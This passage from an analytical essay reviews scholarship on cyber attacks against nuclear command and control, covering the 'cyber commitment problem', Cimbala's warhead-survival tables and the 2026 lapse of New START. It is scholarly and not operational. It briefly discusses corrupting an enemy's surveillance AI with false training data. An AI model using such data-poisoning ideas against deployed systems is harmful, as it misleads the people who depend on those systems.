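Gartzke and Lindsay start from this need for secrecy. A state can reveal its nuclear weapons without making them much less effective, since nobody can reliably stop them all. Openness about arsenals helps deterrence because both sides can see roughly how much damage a war would do and are less likely to misjudge each other. But a cyber attack on nuclear command usually works only while the victim is unaware of it, so the attacker cannot reveal its advantage without losing it. Gartzke and Lindsay call this the "cyber commitment problem".

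Suppose a state has secretly disabled part of its rival's nuclear command. In a crisis it stands firm, because it believes the rival cannot retaliate properly. The rival also stands firm, because it believes its deterrent still works. Each expects the other to back down, and neither does. Gartzke and Lindsay work out what would happen in six situations, depending on whether an attacker has compromised the system and what the target believes:

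| | System intact | System compromised |
|---|---|---|
| Target notices nothing | Deterrence holds | War |
| Target believes it has found an intrusion it cannot fix | The rival can bluff, or the target may fire early | The attacker can coerce, or the target may fire early |
| Target believes it has found and fixed an intrusion | Hostility spirals | Hostility spirals |

They place Cimbala's scenarios in the middle row, where the target sees holes in its warning system and fears losing its weapons. They accept that such a target might fire early, but point out that it might also compromise because it has learned that it is weaker than it thought. A target that never notices the attack doesn't learn this, so they consider an unnoticed attack the greater danger. They think this danger is most likely to arise between a strong state and a weak one, such as the United States and North Korea, but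 they describe the added risk of nuclear war as small.

Gartzke and Lindsay explain how a perfectly successful cyber attack could cause a war, which Cimbala does not. Their explanation depends on the attacker trusting its own sabotage enough to risk a nuclear strike. The war-game study *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023) suggests that some people would. Its 580 players did not immediately rush to strike first when they feared weaknesses in their own nuclear command. Overconfidence in their ability to exploit the other side's weaknesses was more dangerous, because it encouraged more aggressive campaigns against its nuclear forces. Players in a game do not risk their own cities, but the result favours Gartzke and Lindsay's explanation over Cimbala's emphasis on panic.

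### Could an attacker do it?

Matt Caylor (2016), a US Navy officer, thinks the danger is exaggerated. In *The Cyber Threat to Nuclear Deterrence*, he points out that American nuclear weapons are not online, their control systems use designs that outsiders do not know, the command system has backups, and people check each other at every stage. He estimates that an attack like Stuxnet on nuclear weapons would cost billions of dollars, which rules out terrorists and criminals. A nuclear-armed state could afford it but could not count on complete success, and even a few surviving weapons would be enough to deter it. He expects spying to be the main threat, but thinks it might strengthen deterrence by showing an adversary how capable the other side's forces are.

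Caylor makes a strong case that hackers could not launch or detonate an American weapon. His point about complete success also applies to Gartzke and Lindsay's argument, since a careful leader would hesitate to risk losing a city by relying on malware. He is less convincing on warning and communications. Stuxnet reached Iranian equipment that was not connected to the internet, so keeping a system offline is not a complete defence. He also assumes that the victim will recognise spying as spying. His 2016 cost estimate may be out of date.

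Experts also dispute how well the United States protects its nuclear networks. Bruce Blair wrote in 2010 that investigations of the firewalls around them had found "glaring weaknesses". Cimbala quoted this in 2016, but added in a footnote that one reviewer called Blair's assessment "patently false". He did not say what evidence the reviewer had. Gartzke and Lindsay cite an unclassified summary of a 2015 government audit, which said that "known capability gaps or deficiencies remain" in nuclear command and control, but this does not show that a hacker could exploit them. Outsiders cannot settle the matter because the relevant details are secret.

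Recent conflicts are somewhat reassuring. Russia used cyber attacks in its war on Ukraine while President Putin made nuclear threats, and Trinkunas and Lin find that new battlefield technologies have not so far contributed to nuclear escalation. Hackers also joined in when India and Pakistan, both nuclear powers, fought for four days in May 2025. Police in the Indian state of Maharashtra counted about 1.5 million attempted attacks on Indian websites but said only about 150 succeeded. Pakistani media claimed that a cyber attack had shut down around 70 per cent of India's power grid, which the Indian government denied. Nobody has publicly shown that hackers disrupted either country's nuclear command. The claim about the grid is closer to what Cimbala fears than the hacking was, because leaders who believed it could have misjudged the state of the war.

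Schneider reports a similar pattern across studies of past cyber operations, war games and surveys, which have mostly found that cyber attacks do not make crises more violent. She also criticizes much of the writing on cyber attacks and nuclear stability for relying on untested guesses about what hackers can do and how leaders would react. Cimbala's account of the four failures is open to that criticism, although almost none of the cases in the studies she reports involved an attack on nuclear command.

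### Digital modernisation and AI

The United States is replacing older nuclear command equipment with digital systems. Cimbala and Lowther think this gives Russia and China more opportunities for deception, and Schneider agrees that attacks on trust in data carry the greatest risk of escalation. She adds that a network that passes everything through a few large hubs is efficient and easy to control, but an attacker who disables a hub can do enormous damage, which makes a deliberate first strike more tempting. A network with many small hubs and alternative routes survives attacks better but costs more and is less efficient.

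In Schneider's analysis, separating nuclear networks from conventional ones to reduce entanglement has both a benefit and a risk. Separation makes an attack on conventional forces less likely to look nuclear. But if the nuclear network still depends on a few hubs, an attacker can be more certain of what it is hitting. Schneider expects a separate network with many routes to be the most resilient and the most expensive.

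Trinkunas and Lin suggest that artificial intelligence could reduce misperception in a crisis by picking out real signals from a mass of data. It could also learn from data that an enemy has corrupted, give leaders false information, or make them overconfident. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* gives some support to Cimbala's worry about handing decisions to machines, since the players in its war game tended to respond to weaknesses in their command systems by automating decisions or giving commanders authority in advance. The Soviet Union reacted similarly during the Cold War, developing launch on warning and an automatic response because it worried that its forces might not survive an attack.

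### What Cimbala recommends

In 2022, Cimbala's main advice was that political and military leaders should regularly play war games in which cyber weapons affect a nuclear crisis. The games can be simple, but the players should have too little information and too little time. He warned that other states may suspect that such games are preparation for an attack on their systems. Able Archer shows that this worry is reasonable, so announcing the games beforehand would help.

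War games would prepare leaders for confusion but would not stop their own agencies from causing it. To address this, Gartzke and Lindsay want the president and the defence secretary to understand and approve any operation against another country's nuclear command, whatever its purpose. Leaders entering a crisis would then at least know what their own side had already done to the opponent's networks. Gartzke and Lindsay doubt that a treaty banning such operations would work, because nobody could verify compliance.

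## Can cyber weapons strengthen a nuclear deterrent?

Cimbala thinks cyber weapons can sometimes strengthen a nuclear deterrent, if the opponent is weak. He allowed in 2011 that in "some fortuitous cases" the United States might use nuclear deterrence and cyber war as "joint multipliers" to prevail in a crisis or a war. The opponent would have few or no nuclear weapons and inferior conventional forces. The stronger state would attack the opponent's networks early and aggressively, and would say nothing about its own nuclear weapons.

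### Weak opponents

Cimbala's example was Russia's five-day war with Georgia in August 2008, when hackers' targets included senior Georgian government offices and the American and British embassies. Russia made no explicit nuclear threat, but he thought its nuclear arsenal would have been much more visible if Georgia had already joined NATO or the fighting had spread to a NATO member.

Russia's war in Georgia shows that a nuclear power can use cyber attacks in a small war without causing a nuclear crisis. It is poor evidence that cyber attacks and nuclear weapons make each other more effective. Russia would almost certainly have won without the hackers, and nothing suggests that disabled websites made its nuclear weapons more frightening. Cimbala gave a simpler explanation in 2022, that the war ended without spreading because Russia had a one-sided military advantage.

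The United States has since provided clearer examples. In June 2025 it bombed Iran's nuclear sites at Fordo, Natanz and Isfahan, and General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, publicly credited Cyber Command with supporting the strikes. Officials revealed so little that experts interviewed by DefenseScoop (2025) could only suggest how the command might have helped. In The Record's *US used cyber weapons to disrupt Iranian air defenses during 2025 strikes* (2026), unnamed officials said that American operators had disrupted a military system connected to the three sites, which helped stop Iran from firing missiles at the aircraft. The operators attacked a weak point elsewhere on the network, so they did not have to break into a fortified site. The officials would not say what kind of device they attacked.

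As American forces captured Venezuelan President Nicolás Maduro in January 2026, cyber operations cut the power in the capital and disrupted air defence radar and handheld radios, according to officials. Cyber Command has acknowledged its part, and its commander praised his staff in *Posture Statement of General Joshua M. Rudd* (2026) for combining cyber effects and intelligence with the mission. Weeks later the United States went to war with Iran. Caine named Cyber Command among the "first movers" and, according to Nextgov's *How Cyber Command contributed to Operation Epic Fury against Iran* (2026), said that cyber and space operations had left Iran "without the ability to see, coordinate or respond effectively".

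These operations fit Cimbala's condition, since neither Iran nor Venezuela had nuclear weapons. But the officials credited cyber attacks with helping aircraft and commandos, and none said that nuclear weapons contributed anything. Erica Lonergan, a cyber policy specialist, told The Record that Iran and Venezuela were ideal cases for cyber operations and warned against drawing conclusions from them about China. She is right to be cautious, because the success Caine described in Iran is close to what a nuclear-armed government would fear most.

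The American operations may still help deterrence in a way that Cimbala does not discuss. American officials announced the results but kept the methods secret, so other governments have reason to doubt their air defences without knowing which flaw to fix. That doubt could make them more careful, but it could also lead a nuclear-armed government to give its commanders more freedom to fire without approval.

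Cyber tools might strengthen deterrence more by hiding a state's own nuclear weapons than by attacking an enemy's. Trinkunas and Lin suggest that a defender could feed false data to an enemy's surveillance network, or corrupt the data that trains its artificial intelligence. An enemy that could not be sure of finding every mobile missile would have less reason to strike first. Unlike joint multipliers, this deception could work against a strong opponent. However, it deters only if the enemy suspects that its data might be false. An enemy that trusts the data may attack, believing it has found every missile.

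### A deterrent aimed at networks and power supplies

In 2012 Cimbala considered a much closer combination, in which the United States and Russia would each keep a minimum deterrent aimed at the other's information systems and infrastructure. He reasoned that if each side deployed about 1,000 warheads, it could expect hundreds to survive a first strike and would have to limit its targets. A side that fired its surviving warheads at the enemy's remaining nuclear forces would soon run out. Destroying cities would be easy but would serve no military aim, so he would hold that threat in reserve to deter the enemy from attacking cities.

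He proposed targeting electricity, transport, refineries, depots and the industries that support the armed forces instead, along with parts of the enemy's warning and command systems. The aim would be to paralyse the opponent's decision-making and limit its military options. Cimbala thought this might require little physical damage, "provided an imaginative cyber component survived the other side's attack". He did not fully settle which weapons to use. The plan includes nuclear warheads, malware and long-range conventional missiles, some of which might carry devices that burn out electronics.

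Cimbala raises three objections to his own proposal. The first is that it might tempt governments to strike first. A government that knows its networks are vulnerable may not want to wait, especially since it can conceal a cyber attack more easily than a missile attack. Cimbala calls this concern "not unreasonable" and does not answer it. He reported in 2014 that Russia's deputy prime minister, Dmitry Rogozin, had already warned that information weapons were becoming first-strike weapons. The proposal would probably add to such fears, because tools that can wreck an enemy's command system in retaliation can also wreck it in a surprise attack.

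Cimbala also asks whether the threat would be frightening enough. Some strategists believe that only the certain destruction of a regime or its society will deter a determined attacker. Cimbala replies that deterring leaders has never required so large a threat. McGeorge Bundy, President Kennedy's national security adviser, described ten nuclear weapons on ten cities as a "disaster beyond history", and Kennedy's advisers in the Cuban missile crisis were anxious to avoid war although the United States had far more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union. This is a good argument for a small arsenal but a weak one for Cimbala's choice of targets, because Bundy was talking about cities, which the plan is meant to spare.

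A footnote in the same article contains a better answer to the objection, but it weakens the proposal. Cimbala writes that even "small" nuclear attacks on infrastructure would do "historically unprecedented damage" and that recovery would take a long time. A threat to do that much damage is not too mild, but it contradicts the idea that the physical damage would be minimal. Using only malware and conventional missiles might limit the damage, but the threat would lose most of what makes nuclear retaliation frightening. Cimbala wants both the fear that nuclear weapons cause and the restraint that cyber weapons seem to offer, and a single attack is unlikely to provide both.

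The last objection is that nobody knows how to end a cyber war, or the cyber part of a larger one. The victim may not know whom to negotiate with. Nuclear explosions may destroy the power grids, satellite links and cables that negotiators need, and third parties may exploit the confusion. Cimbala responds by adding conventional long-range missiles to the plan, on launchers that Russia could verify were separate from the nuclear ones. This might reduce the nuclear damage, but it would not help the two sides stop fighting, because the plan would still attack the systems the enemy's leaders would need to order a ceasefire. He warns later in the article that without careful coordination neither state could end a war against an opponent that was "brain dead as well as partly but not completely disarmed".

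### What the 2012 calculation shows

Cimbala next asked whether forces this small could retaliate at all. He used his modified version of James Tritten's model to estimate how many warheads each side could still use in a second strike. In the model, forces are on either high alert, as in a crisis, or day-to-day alert, and they either launch on warning or ride out the attack. Each side has 1,000 warheads deployed on a mix of land-based missiles, submarines and bombers. Cimbala described these forces as illustrations rather than predictions.

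To include a cyber attack, Cimbala assumed it would neutralise as many surviving weapons as the physical attack. The victim would be as badly off as if it had suffered another round of nuclear strikes, which he called fighting "World War III-b".

| Warheads left to retaliate | High alert, launch on warning | High alert, riding out | Day-to-day alert, launch on warning | Day-to-day alert, riding out |
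|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia, physical attack | 438.73 | 365.61 | 292.49 | 219.37 |
| Russia, physical and cyber attack | 195.79 | 163.16 | 130.53 | 97.89 |
| United States, physical attack | 442.03 | 368.36 | 294.69 | 221.02 |
| United States, physical and cyber attack | 209.80 | 174.84 | 139.87 | 104.90 |

With a limit of 500 warheads each, the physical attack alone leaves Russia with 114.58 to 229.16 warheads and the United States with 119.46 to 238.92. Adding the cyber attack reduces these ranges to 55.96 to 111.91 for Russia and 61.86 to 123.71 for the United States. Cimbala concluded that either country could still inflict unprecedented and socially unacceptable damage.

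That conclusion is fairly safe if Bundy's ten warheads are enough to deter. In the worst case for Russia at the 1,000 limit, a cyber attack would have to stop about 95 per cent of the 219 remaining warheads to leave only ten.

The calculation is much less informative about cyber attacks, because Cimbala assumed their effect and did not measure it. The article does not print the formula, so how it works has to be inferred from the published numbers. At the 1,000 limit, the cyber attack leaves Russia with about 45 per cent of its retaliating warheads and the United States with about 47 per cent, whatever the alert level and launch policy. If the physical attack accounts for most of the 561 warheads missing from Russia's best case, the cyber attack cannot literally remove "as many", since only 439 are left. The results look more like a similar proportional loss applied twice. Taking 44 per cent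 of 44 per cent of 1,000 gives about 190, close to the published 196 for Russia, though the match is looser for the United States.

A real cyber attack would affect some launch policies more than others. If it only blinded Russia's warning system, a Russian government that had planned to ride out a nuclear attack could still retaliate with as many warheads as before. A government that had planned to launch on warning would have to ride out the nuclear attack instead. By Cimbala's figures, its retaliation would fall from 439 warheads to 366 on high alert, or from 292 to 219 on day-to-day alert. The loss is 73 warheads either way, whereas his flat discount removes 243 in the best case.

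An attack on communications could be far worse than the table implies, because crews who never receive an order may not fire. Cimbala expected "ragged retaliations" that would depend more on submarines and mobile missiles, which a flat discount cannot represent. In 2022 he quoted Bruce Blair's statement that there were "no widely accepted methods" for calculating how command systems would perform in wartime. The table's cyber rows are therefore best read as an illustration of a severe attack.

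The numbers do support the idea of waiting for nuclear strikes to land before retaliating. Trinkunas and Lin argue that the United States could do this if it relied on submarines and bombers and gave up its land-based missiles. In Cimbala's model, a state that stops planning to launch on warning loses a sixth of its retaliation on high alert and a quarter on day-to-day alert. In return, a hacker who fakes a missile attack can no longer provoke it into firing. The model includes land-based missiles, so these fractions are only a rough guide to how much retaliation the United States would lose.

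The 2014 article *Nuclear Deterrence and Cyber* does not include a cyber attack in its calculations. Cimbala compared limits of 1,550 and 1,000 warheads, then added missile and air defences that stop between 20 and 80 per cent of the retaliating warheads. At the 1,000 limit, the American figures are the same as in 2012, but Russia's best case drops from 438.73 to 342.08, presumably because he assumed a different mix of Russian forces. Even against the strongest defences, Russia could deliver 57 warheads and the United States 74 if both sides were on high alert and rode out the attack before retaliating.

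Cimbala had tested the same defences in 2012 but never combined them with the cyber attack. Combining them in his harshest case, where each side has 500 warheads, is on day-to-day alert and rides out the attack, leaves about 11 Russian and 12 American warheads, barely more than Bundy's ten. This is an extreme case, because Cimbala considered defences that good optimistic for the time. But it shows how a small force that looks safe against each danger separately could come close to failing against all of them together.

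### Do smaller arsenals make cyber attacks more dangerous?

Cimbala finds it ironic that nuclear arms reductions, which he otherwise welcomes, make cyber attacks more alarming by leaving less margin for error. In 2022 he added that the Cold War superpowers had kept spare weapons partly because they did not trust some of their nuclear systems to work.

Cimbala cites James Wood Forsyth, B. Chance Saltzman and Gary Schaub, who argued in 2010 that the United States might need fewer than 400 warheads on intercontinental launchers. He also cites a report critical of this view by Keith Payne and James Schlesinger, and does not choose between the two. His 2012 figures fit the first view better. When the warhead limit falls from 1,000 to 500, the share of retaliating warheads left after the cyber attack rises from 45 to 49 per cent for Russia and from 47 to 52 per cent for the United States. Smaller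 forces therefore do not lose a larger share in his model, but they have fewer weapons left and less room for a mistake in the assumptions.

Warheads are also a poor measure of redundancy against hackers. Putting more of them on the same missile does not give leaders another way to send the launch order. A country with 400 warheads and several independent communication links could be safer from a cyber attack than one with 4,000 warheads that all depend on a single network. Cimbala is right that spare capacity matters, but spare communication links probably matter more than spare warheads.

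New START, the 2010 treaty that capped American and Russian deployed strategic warheads at 1,550 each, expired on 5 February 2026. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* noted that the expiry left strategic nuclear weapons without a treaty cap for the first time since 1972. It also cited an Axios report that the two countries might keep observing the limits informally, though neither president had agreed to this. On the day the treaty expired, President Trump said he wanted experts to work on a "new, improved, and modernized" treaty instead of an extension, but the Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026) found no active negotiations.

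There were still none six months later. The Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that Moscow had offered to keep the main limits for a time, but Washington wanted a better agreement that included China. A source told the newspaper that the two governments were not in dialogue and that Russia saw no point in new proposals. In November, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised to discuss nuclear risks, but they set no timetable and announced no arms control talks, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

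The reductions that worried Cimbala have therefore stalled, and the arsenals may start to grow. Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American team that negotiated New START, warned senators that Russia could race ahead in loading extra warheads onto its missiles, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*. With extra warheads, more might survive a first strike, but they would do little to protect the command system from hackers. Without the treaty, each side also has fewer open ways to check the other's forces, and so more reason to do it by breaking into the other's networks.

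Cimbala's concern about small arsenals now applies best to China. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) puts China's stockpile at more than 600 warheads, against more than 5,000 each for the United States and Russia. Cimbala's 500-warhead case is similar in size, but it gives both sides equal forces, so the attacker never has many more weapons than its victim. China could face an attacker with far more weapons, so a cyber attack that reduced its ability to retaliate even modestly would matter more than the 2012 figures suggest.
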